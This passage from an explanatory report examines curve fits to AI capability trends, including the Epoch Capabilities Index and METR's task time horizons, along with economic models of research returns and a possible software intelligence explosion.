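|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 38.5 | 40.8 | 2.3 |
| 1 year | 45.5 | 51.3 | 5.8 |
| 2 years | 59.5 | 75.8 | 16.3 |

This helps explain why several curves did about as well as the reasoning split in a test of six-month forecasts. After two years, the 16-point gap would be equivalent to about 60 times as much effective compute.

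Looking for acceleration within the period of reasoning models is a more direct test. If the slope had risen smoothly from 6 to 14 points a year and kept rising at that pace, it should have been about 5 points a year steeper in the second half of the period than in the first. In the scores that Epoch AI published in September, the record rose from 136.6 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, or 14.8 points a year. From GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose to 162.5, or 14.9 points a year.

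The near-perfect match between the two rates is partly luck. Given the uncertainty in the scores of o1-mini and Fable 5, the first rate could be from 13 to 19 points a year and the second from 11 to 19. Starting with o1 in December 2024 instead of o1-mini lowers the first rate to 11.5 and makes progress appear to accelerate. Still, a straight line is the simplest reading of these two years, and they don't support the more extreme curves, in which the slope would have grown very quickly by now.

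Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear in the sense that a 10-point gain should be equally impressive at any level, but steady gains in points don't necessarily mean steady growth in effective compute. If k rises as developers expand reasoning training, the index could rise in a straight line while growth in effective compute slows.

### How measurement can create a bend

A change in the mix of benchmarks can produce a break or a curve in an index even if the models keep improving at the same rate. Suppose that models improve by 20 points a year at mathematics and programming and by 8 points a year at everything else, and that an index averages its tests. The index rises 11 points a year if a quarter of the tests are in the fast fields, and 17 points a year if three quarters are. A sudden change in the mix would look like a change of slope, and a gradual one would look like continuing acceleration.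 The effect would be less simple in the ECI, which uses 41 benchmarks and weights them by how much information they carry. But the risk is real, because many recent benchmarks test the skills that developers train for. The Rosetta Stone team's refits to random subsets of benchmarks tested only the average rate of progress, not the break.

According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Saturation can hide further progress. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, an improvement of one capability unit can raise a score from 50% to 73%, but near the top it raises the score only from 95% to 98%. If 3% of the answer keys are wrong, even that small gain may not appear. An index made up mostly of old tests would therefore seem to slow down, then speed up when its maintainers add harder ones.

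New benchmarks bring the opposite problem. The Rosetta Stone paper notes that its estimates probably overstate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because hardly any models have done well on them yet. The first model to do well may therefore score too high on the index, at least until more results come in and the index is recalculated.

Release dates add another source of error because an index dates models by when they were released, not when they were trained. If companies cut the delay between training and release from eight months to two over the course of a year, the public would see eighteen months of progress in twelve. If the models were improving by 14 points a year, the index would rise 21 points that year, and its growth would then return to 14 points a year. Cutting the delay gradually over several years would raise the apparent rate by less but for longer.

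GPT-4 probably shows how much timing matters. It led the ECI for almost a year after its release in March 2023, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls a record run. Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024 by only 0.3 points. Over the next twelve months, non-reasoning models gained 11 points, almost twice the 6 points a year of their fitted line. Their scores are above the line at both ends and below it in the middle, so a single slope does not describe even the non-reasoning models well.

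GPT-4 may have been unusually good for its time. If so, the flat year after it makes the old rate look too slow and the acceleration too large. Starting the comparison with Claude 3 Opus creates the opposite error, because that model was well below the trend line. The true rate before reasoning models was probably between 6 and 11 points a year, so the later rate of 14 would be 1.3 to 2.3 times as fast. The break in the Rosetta Stone data comes five months before the first reasoning models, at about the time ordinary models began to improve quickly again, which suggests that reasoning training was not the only cause of the acceleration.

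## Curve fits to the length of tasks that AI completes

METR's time horizon measures AI capability by the time a skilled person needs for a task, a more familiar unit than a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has no meaning outside the index's statistical model. The horizon of the best models doubled about every six and a half months between 2019 and 2025, but about every three months among models released since 2024. Researchers have fitted several kinds of curve to this apparent acceleration, but the longest horizons are the least certain, and a single speed-up fits the data about as well as a continuing one.

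### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR gives people with the right expertise a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. The shortest tasks are small steps in software engineering, and the longest take eight hours or more. AI models then attempt the same tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the time a task takes human experts strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. For each model, METR fits an S-shaped curve:

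p = σ(β·(ln h − ln t))

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the capability index. The slope β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because p is 50% when t equals h. The 80% horizon is shorter, at h·e^(−1.39/β).

Two models with similar 80% horizons can therefore have very different 50% horizons. On METR's original tasks, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to figures collected in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 289 and 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. These figures imply a β of about 0.82 for GPT-5 and 0.58 for Opus 4.5. The formula then gives both models a success rate just under 90% on a ten-minute task, but on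 an eight-hour task it gives 26% for GPT-5 and 43% for Opus 4.5. The 50% horizon more than doubled because the later model did better on long tasks, though it was hardly more or less reliable on short ones.

The time horizon measures capability, so either a larger training run or a better method can lengthen it. It also moves closely with the capability index. The Rosetta Stone paper found that the logarithm of the horizon is roughly linear in its capability score, with an R² of 0.85, so the score accounts for 85% of the variation. Steady gains on the index should therefore go with exponential growth in the horizon, and a bend in one is only partly independent evidence for a bend in the other. Estimating how much of the horizon's growth comes from software requires a further assumption about how the horizon responds to compute, and the estimate of 3.5× a year from Whitfill and colleagues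 depends on one.

### Doubling times by starting date

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models after expanding its task set from 170 to 228 tasks. The table shows the doubling times for the original and expanded sets. For models from before 2023, the new trend still uses the original estimates.

| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
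|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6× |
| 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9× |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17× |

If growth were exponential throughout, all three starting dates would give about the same doubling time. The fall from 196 days to 89 is large, and it appears with both sets of tasks. But the later periods contain few models, and people chose 2024 as a starting date after seeing that progress seemed faster from then on. METR gives no interval for the doubling time since 2024. Its interval for models since 2023, 107 to 161 days, accounts for chance differences in tasks and test runs but not for the choice of starting date.

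Changing the tasks also changed the trend. On the original tasks, the horizon rose from 8.5 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to 138 minutes for GPT-5, a doubling every 159 days. On the new tasks, it rose from 3.6 to 214 minutes for the same two models, a doubling every 109 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and considers them an improvement overall.

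Converting human time to difficulty may also create a bend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost linearly elsewhere. A model can therefore progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

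The best models passed through this easy stretch between GPT-4 (March 2023, about 4 minutes) and o1 (December 2024, about 40 minutes), so even steady improvement would have looked fast in those months. But the easy stretch cannot explain the later rise in METR's estimates, from an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later. That is a doubling every 3.3 months, in a range where Fithian found no such easy stretch.

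The capability index has a similar problem of scale, and *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that every measure of AI capability does. Hours of human work are easy to interpret, but doubling the length of tasks AI can complete from 5 minutes to 10 may be a smaller or larger advance than doubling it from 5 hours to 10.

### Errors in the human times

METR treats the average time of successful human attempts as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-analyses the data to test how much this matters. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times were twice as long as they should be, every horizon would be too, and the growth from one model to the next would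 stay the same.

An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. Suppose METR recruited stronger experts for harder tasks, and the people who timed the short tasks would have needed twice as long for the long ones. Measured against those people, recent models' horizons would be twice as long, while older models' horizons would not change. The horizon would then have doubled one extra time over the same period, so growth would be faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data.

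Measurements of how long people take are also least reliable for long tasks. Of the 31 tasks in the new set that take eight hours or more, METR timed people on only 5 and estimated the times for the rest.

### The March correction and the limit near 16 hours

In March 2026, METR corrected its analysis, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had little effect on the trend. At 89 days per doubling, horizons doubled about six times between GPT-4o in May 2024 and Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Lowering the last horizon by 20% removes a third of one doubling and lengthens the doubling time to about 94 days.

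Running out of hard tasks is a more serious problem. To locate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. Opus 4.6 could solve some of the hardest tasks in the set. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026) reports a central estimate of 12 hours for the model's horizon, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. GPT-5, released six months earlier, had a horizon of about 3 hours. The central estimate for Opus 4.6 implies a doubling every three months, but the low end of the interval implies one every eight months and the high end one every six weeks. David Rein of METR describes the measurement as "extremely noisy".

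Claude Mythos Preview then reached a time horizon of roughly 16 hours in May 2026, the upper edge of the measurable range, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR considers estimates above that level unreliable with these tasks, so a model with a true horizon of 20 hours would be hard to tell apart from one with a horizon of 100 hours.

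METR has since added harder tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the additions include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models remain weaker where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The new results are evidence against an early plateau on tasks that a computer can check. They do not settle whether growth on those tasks is still speeding up, because exponential improvement is consistent with any growth rate.

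### Doublings that get easier

*AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and co-workers, argues that the horizon could grow super-exponentially because later doublings get easier. A system may have to learn to plan and to recover from mistakes to move from one-hour to two-hour tasks, while one that can already carry out a one-month project may need few new skills for a two-month one.

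Suppose the first doubling takes 7 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is finite:

7 + 6.3 + 5.67 + … = 7/(1 − 0.9) = 70 months

The table compares this with a constant doubling time, starting from a horizon of one hour.

| Doublings | Horizon | Every doubling takes 7 months | Each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
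| 5 | 32 hours | 35 months | 29 months |
| 10 | 1,024 hours | 70 months | 46 months |
| 20 | about 1 million hours | 140 months | 61 months |

The two paths reach their fifth doubling only six months apart, so they would be hard to distinguish early on. The path with shrinking doubling times is hyperbolic, since its horizon becomes infinite after 70 months. Its horizon after t months is h₀·(1 − t/70)^(−6.6).

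An infinite horizon can be meaningful if it is measured relative to human experts, who also fail at long tasks. In a hypothetical example, an expert has a 1% chance per hour of making a mistake that ruins the work, and an AI system's chance falls from 8% to 4%, 2% and then 1%. The length of task that the system completes half the time doubles at each step, from about 9 hours to 17, 35 and 69. The length at which the system is half as likely to succeed as the expert goes from about 10 hours to 23 and 69, and then has no limit, because the system has become as reliable as the expert at every length.

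METR's published horizon is of the first kind. It compares each model with a fixed success rate of 50%, so it would stay finite even if a model became exactly as reliable as a person. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for human failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the argument implies an infinite horizon only for a measure that directly compares the success rates of models and people.

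Early results fell short of the fast version of this forecast. A commenter on tdo's post noted in August 2025 that the super-exponential line in *AI 2027* reached an 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of that year. Opus 4.5, released that November, had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about a ninth of that. The acceleration could still be slower or come later. AI help with research could also shorten later doublings. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was already progressing very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of such help.

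### A hyperbolic fit and its correction

Soon after METR published its results for GPT-5, a contributor to an online forum fitted a hyperbolic curve to the horizons:

H = C/(T − t)^q

T is the date at which the horizon H becomes infinite, and it is later for larger q. The fit put T in November 2025 with q = 1, May 2026 with q = 2, and November 2026 with q = 3. Even the simplest version, with q = 1, seemed to have only a third of the squared error of an exponential curve.

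The comparison favored the hyperbolic curves. They were fitted to minimize errors in the horizon itself, while the exponential was fitted to minimize errors in the horizon's logarithm. The contributor then scored both on errors in the horizon itself. On that scale, missing GPT-5's horizon by 20% counts about 650 times as much as missing GPT-4's by 20%, so a curve fitted to logarithms is bound to look worse for the newest models.

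When a reader fitted an exponential by the same procedure as the hyperbolic curves, it now fitted better than the hyperbolic curve with q = 2, with a total error of 0.107 against 0.141. The contributor accepted the correction. The reader's curve doubled every four and a half months, faster than METR's long-run trend, because this procedure gives most of the weight to recent models. All three forecast dates for an infinite horizon have since passed, and METR still finds tasks that the best models cannot do.

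### An S-curve

Growth that looks exponential can be the first half of an S-curve, which steepens until an inflection point and then levels off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to METR's results for 15 leading models, the last from November 2025. The fitted curve's inflection point is 6 June 2025, so if the fit is right, growth has already begun to slow.

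Later models soon exceeded this curve's ceiling. An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. The best horizon was about 100 minutes at the inflection point, around June 2025, so the ceiling is a little above three hours. Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15 models, had a horizon of almost five hours on the same tasks. Opus 4.6 has an estimated horizon of 12 hours on the newer tasks, and the change of tasks can explain only a small part of the gap between that estimate and the ceiling.

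This S-curve had a squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but the comparison has the same flaw as the first hyperbolic fit. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues fitted and scored the horizon in minutes. They acknowledge that the two are not directly comparable.

Their second model is harder to dismiss. It treats the horizon as the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning training:

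h = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

In the fit, the base curve passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning curve was projected to pass its own in June 2026. The model's forecasts stay close to those from METR's exponential until about July 2026, so results from the first half of 2026 could not distinguish between the two.

Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves can look exponential for a long time. If each breakthrough multiplies the horizon by 10 over two years and then stops helping, and a new one arrives every two years, the horizon grows about 3.2× a year on average for as long as the breakthroughs continue. A fit to past horizons cannot show whether another breakthrough is coming, and they leave that question to people who know the field. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say they aim to show how fragile the forecasts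 are. METR's November results, in which growth was still described as exponential, are mild evidence against the date Ge and colleagues gave for the slowdown, but a few months of data on new tasks are a weak test.

### One change of slope

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, interprets the records as showing one change of slope, with the horizon growing about 3× a year before 2024 and about 10× a year afterwards. The later rate corresponds to a doubling every three and a half months, somewhat slower than the 89-day doubling time in METR's table. Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves also favoured separate lines for ordinary and reasoning models.

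The essay attributes the faster growth to the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, which cannot continue at that pace once it uses a sizeable share of training compute. It therefore expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027 and return to a doubling every seven months. Two years at the faster rate would still leave horizons about ten times as long as they would have been at the old rate, a gain equal to two extra years of progress at that rate. Companies would have achieved this without increasing compute any faster than before, so it would count here as a large but temporary burst of software progress.

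According to the essay, better tools around the models, or models that help with research, could still speed growth up further before reinforcement learning runs into its limits.

Readers of the essay pointed out that growth in the 80% horizon may already have slowed. The 50% and 80% horizons used to rise together. According to one commenter, the 80% horizon rose quickly as reinforcement learning expanded, then returned to its earlier slope after o3 in April 2025. On METR's original tasks, it rose from 20 minutes for o3 to 27 minutes for Opus 4.5 seven months later. At that pace, it would take well over a year to double. Another reader found that the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 lies on a straight line through those of o3 and GPT-5.2, though its 50% horizon is far above the trend. Noise in the 50% estimates could explain part of the difference.

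Measurements from actual work show a similar split between the 50% and 80% horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents complete its research tasks without help. From March to October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Applying METR's formula to the middle of each range gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. The same calculation gives an 80% horizon of 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October. The 80% figures are very rough because there are only two groups of tasks, and none of the tasks are as short as 16 minutes.

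The 50% horizon on this work is therefore several times shorter than METR's estimates for leading models, but growing at a broadly similar rate. Ramez Naam emphasizes the gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks, and that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. His criticism applies more to forecasts of when AI will do long projects reliably than to the claim that the 50% horizon has been growing exponentially.

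### Four curves through the same records

A small example shows how little we can conclude from the records. It uses four of the horizons that Lee lists: 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The exponential in the table is the straight line that best fits the logarithms of these horizons. The other three curves pass exactly through the first, second and last records, so GPT-5's horizon can be used to check them. For the quadratic curve, the logarithm of the horizon is a quadratic function of time.

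| Curve | August 2025 (record: 3 hours) | February 2026 (record: 12 hours) | August 2026 | February 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 3.4 hours | 8 hours | 19 hours | 45 hours |
| One change of slope, in December 2024 | 3.5 hours | 12 hours | 41 hours | 143 hours |
| Quadratic | 3.0 hours | 12 hours | 58 hours | 339 hours |
| Hyperbolic | 2.7 hours | 12 hours | 131 hours | about 100,000 hours |

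All four curves are within 20% of GPT-5's record. The exponential fits worst overall, but it is never off by more than a factor of 1.6. METR's interval for GPT-5 runs from about half to twice the central estimate, so an error of that size doesn't rule out the exponential. The curves' forecasts for a year after the last record range from about a week to 50 years of full-time work, and the hyperbolic curve becomes infinite in the spring of 2027.

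Using data from more AI models would narrow the choice of curve a little, but successive records are not fully independent. Many come from the same few companies, and all the models attempt largely the same tasks. If a few long tasks are unusually easy for AI, every recent horizon will be overestimated, and the trend will seem to bend upward.

METR also could not have used the January tasks to tell which of the four forecasts for August 2026 was right, because all four are above those tasks' ceiling of 16 hours. The 80% horizon is easier to measure because it falls among shorter tasks, where human timings are better. But the two horizons have recently grown at different rates, so a curve that fits one may not fit the other.

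## Models of research effort and AI-driven acceleration

Predicting how growth would change under different conditions requires a model of what causes it, which a curve fitted to past scores does not provide. Economists have a simple model of how research effort produces technical progress, and several researchers have applied it to AI. In this model, efficiency grows exponentially as long as research effort does, and it can grow faster than exponentially if AI systems do the research. Several estimates put AI close to the boundary between a feedback loop that keeps accelerating and one that fades out.

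### The research equation

The model goes back to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones. Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, uses this version in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, which for now can stand for the efficiency gain g, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. R is research effort, such as the number of researchers at work, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β is positive and measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

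growth rate of A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

If research effort stays fixed, growth slows. For example, with λ = β = 1 and δR = 1, A rises by 1 every year, from 1 to 2, 3 and 4, so its yearly growth rate falls from 100% to 50% and then 33%.

If research effort grows exponentially, so does efficiency. Rising effort pushes the growth rate up, harder ideas pull it down, and it settles where the two balance:

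growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research, or r. It is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Progress is exponential for any positive r, and faster when r is higher.

The third possibility is that research effort rises with A itself. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and every 10% gain in efficiency lets the chips run 10% more AI researchers. R is then proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). If r is below one, growth slows despite the feedback, and if r is exactly one, growth is exponential. If r is above one, every advance raises the growth rate and progress is hyperbolic:

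A(t) = A₀ · (1 − t/T)^(−1/(λ−β)), with T = 1/((λ−β) · G)

G is the growth rate at the start, and A becomes infinite at time T. Researchers call this case a software intelligence explosion, because better software sustains it without more chips or human staff.

### Growth in research staff and compute

Recent years look most like the case of exponentially growing effort. Tadepalli cites figures showing that OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3× a year since late 2022 and that headcount at AI laboratories has grown about 2.4×. Research compute has grown too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3× a year and that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments instead of final training runs. Tadepalli also cites a calculation in which compute makes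 up about two thirds of research spending and staff the rest. In that calculation, spending on compute grows 3.7× a year and total research effort grows about 3.2×.

With returns of one, efficiency would therefore grow 2.4× to 3.2× a year, close to the 3× that statistical fits give for pre-training. This is better evidence about the shape of growth than about its speed, because researchers calculate returns by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of effort, so the model must reproduce the observed speed. The model also explains how progress could stay exponential while ideas became harder to find.

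It also implies that progress depends on continued growth in research effort. A company with 1,000 employees that grew 2.4× a year would have more than 6 million after ten years. If effort stopped growing and λ = β = 1, efficiency growth would fall from 2.4× a year to about 1.6× after one year and 1.4× after two.

It is unclear whose effort to count. Tadepalli notes that the number of research and engineering staff across the sector grows only about 23% a year. Dividing his estimate of efficiency growth by that figure would give returns above 4. However, the sector-wide figure includes many people who contribute little to the frontier. The leading companies' own headcounts are too narrow a measure, because these companies also use published work from elsewhere, and they include sales and support staff.

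### Estimates of the returns to research

Published central estimates of r run from a little below one to about two. The lowest comes from a 2024 study of computer chess by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, produced separate figures for language models and computer vision. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give only a range, from 1 to 4, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* Davidson and Thomas Houlden use a central value of 1.2 in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

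The table gives Tadepalli's comparison of these figures. The last column shows how long each doubling of efficiency would take relative to the one before if AI systems did all the research on a fixed stock of chips and duplicated no work (λ = 1).

| Source | Evidence | Returns (range) | Each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 (0.53 to 1.12) | 15% longer |
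| Tadepalli | Mainly inference prices | 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52) | 4% less time |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) | 11% less time |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09) | 13% less time |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 (1.07 to 3.21) | 28% less time |
| Eth and Davidson | Efficiency growth divided by input growth | 1 to 4 | Between the same time and 41% less |

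In practice, how far returns exceed one matters more than whether they exceed it. Suppose efficiency is growing 2.5× a year when AI takes over the research. With returns of 1.07, growth is hyperbolic, but A would take about 17 years to become infinite, and growth would almost certainly hit some physical limit first. With returns of 1.89, A would take a little over two years. If duplicated work lowered λ to 0.5, both times would double.

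These figures also depend on disputed rates of software progress. Anson Ho, in his essay for Epoch AI, says existing estimates of the returns rely on the 3× a year from his 2024 paper, which he now considers too low. Using his best guess of 10× instead would roughly double the estimates. But he also thinks the method attributes too much progress to research effort. If much of the measured progress came from using a few scale-dependent innovations in increasingly large training runs, researchers working with a fixed amount of compute would achieve less than the historical returns suggest.

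### Efficiency and capability as separate conditions

The basic equation treats research effort as one quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli points out that this implausibly implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore divides research into many tasks. He defines capability as the share of those tasks that AI can do, and efficiency as the amount of work that a unit of compute can do on them. The tasks complement one another, so extra work on some cannot fully make up for too little work on others.

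Suppose a company has L human researchers, AI labour equivalent to another X researchers, and AI systems that can do a share α of the tasks. Research effort then has two ceilings:

R ≤ L + X and R ≤ L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another, and Tadepalli's baseline value is 0.61. At that value, if a company has 1,000 researchers and AI can do half the tasks, effort cannot exceed the equivalent of about 5,900 researchers, even with unlimited AI labour. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the ceiling rises to about 366,000. But if the company's chips can run only enough AI to match 2,000 researchers, effort cannot exceed the equivalent of 3,000 researchers, however many tasks AI can do.

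Both ceilings must rise quickly enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The conditions for an explosion are:

λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

η is the percentage rise in efficiency when technology advances by 1%, and μ is the resulting percentage fall in the share of tasks that only humans can do. Tadepalli turns each condition into a ratio of growth rates that must exceed one. He measures growth in log points, so a rate of 0.92 a year means growth by a factor of e^0.92, or about 2.5×, each year.

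Dividing efficiency growth of 0.92 by staff growth of 0.86 gives returns of 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). The 0.92 is a weighted average of four rates. Half the weight goes to the fall in the cost of running open models, after allowing for cheaper chips. The rest is split equally among the statistical fit for pre-training, the nine-month halving time for image recognition, and the scale-independent part of the gains in the retraining experiments. That last rate is only 0.09, and leaving it out while keeping the other weights in proportion would raise the returns to about 1.26.

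Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon. He assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones, and he estimates how research work is divided between short and long tasks. Under this model, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work humans still do. Counting only horizon growth from software, he estimates capability returns of 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22).

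The 60% figure is a weak point because it comes from just 15 of METR's tasks, those that took people more than four hours. Including all tasks that took more than one hour lowers the figure to about 30% and the estimate of capability returns to about 1.4. Setting σ to zero, so that tasks cannot substitute for one another, has about the same effect. With both changes, the returns fall to about 0.5.

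Tadepalli then drew all six inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. He says the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence, and the data are too noisy and too historical to support a precise probability. He considers a different result more robust, which is that returns were lower for efficiency than for capability in 80% of draws.

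The rate of efficiency progress matters more to the outcome than all the other inputs combined. Among the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, none led to an explosion, compared with 85% among the fastest fifth. The rates of software progress from other methods show how much depends on this figure:

| Efficiency growth | Returns, counting staff only | Returns, counting staff and research compute |
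|---|---|---|
| 2.1× a year (retraining experiments) | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 3× a year (statistical fit) | 1.3 | 0.96 |
| 6× a year (capability index) | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 10× a year (Anson Ho's best guess) | 2.7 | 2.0 |

These rates are for training, but the condition is about inference efficiency, which determines how many AI researchers a company can run. The two can diverge, for example when a developer overtrains a small model so that it takes less compute to run. The acceleration model also leaves out compute for experiments, which many researchers expect to be the main obstacle.

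### The compute bottleneck

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to run. If a company has enough chips for ten large experiments a month, a million AI researchers may learn little more from them than a thousand would. A standard formula for combining research labour L with compute for experiments E, giving them equal weight, is:

R = (½ · L^ρ + ½ · E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, a shortage of either input limits progress. If L and E both start at 1 and only labour increases, research effort cannot exceed 2^(−1/ρ). With ρ = −0.2 the limit is 32, close to the 30-fold speed-up that *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives for an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers. With ρ = −0.5 the limit is 4, and with ρ = −0.1 it is about 1,000. At a 30-fold speed-up, a year's progress would take 12 days, but progress would not keep accelerating.

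The evidence on how well labour can replace compute conflicts. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between the two, which equals 1/(1 − ρ) in this formula. A value above one means labour can replace compute without limit, and zero means labour cannot replace compute at all. They found 2.58 when they counted all research compute, but a value indistinguishable from zero when they counted experiments at the scale of the largest models. So the answer depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

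A commenter on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* answered this objection by arguing that the ratio of labour to compute has already varied by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. The post's author found this a convincing reason to doubt values of ρ as low as −0.2 in the simple formula. The argument is less convincing if the scarce input is experiments near the size of the largest models, because a company with more chips also trains larger models.

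Another reply, from Forethought, is that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient. If efficiency improves tenfold, the same chips can run ten times as many experiments on models of a given capability. This helps if researchers need models of a certain capability to test an idea, but not if the idea's benefit appears only above a certain amount of compute.

Training compute could also be a bottleneck if the main innovations depend on scale. In the essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho suggests that AI researchers might get around this with better data, or by finding innovations that give large gains without larger training runs. He suspects such innovations are hard to find, because otherwise people would have found them already. Forethought suggests that an explosion that began after training runs reached 10³² FLOP might also draw on many methods that don't work at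 10²⁷ FLOP. Ho expects automated research to speed up progress but leans toward thinking it won't cause an explosion. He puts the chance of a 100,000-fold efficiency gain within a year at about 15%.

### How much AI has to help

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine researchers, worked out how much each new AI model would have to raise research productivity for progress to accelerate without more chips or staff. Their condition multiplies the three links of the feedback loop:

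returns to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per e-fold gain in efficiency > 1

They set the returns to one because they assume both efficiency and research effort have grown about 3× a year. For the last term, they use a gain of 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for every 2.7-fold (e-fold) rise in effective compute. Each extra point on the index must therefore raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

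The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. In a later survey, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Claude made them about 4× as productive, which is a gain of about 9% per point over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the 4× is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4× to 2×, which would be 2% to 4% per point.

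The threshold of 15% is much less certain than the comparison suggests. The 6.5 comes from a regression of scores on compute across models, which can credit compute with the effect of better methods. The slopes within the LLaMA families imply about 4 points. Changing that figure and the assumed rate of software progress moves the threshold to either side of 9%:

| Software progress | Threshold at 6.5 points | Threshold at 4 points |
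|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 15% | 25% |
| 10× a year | 7% | 12% |

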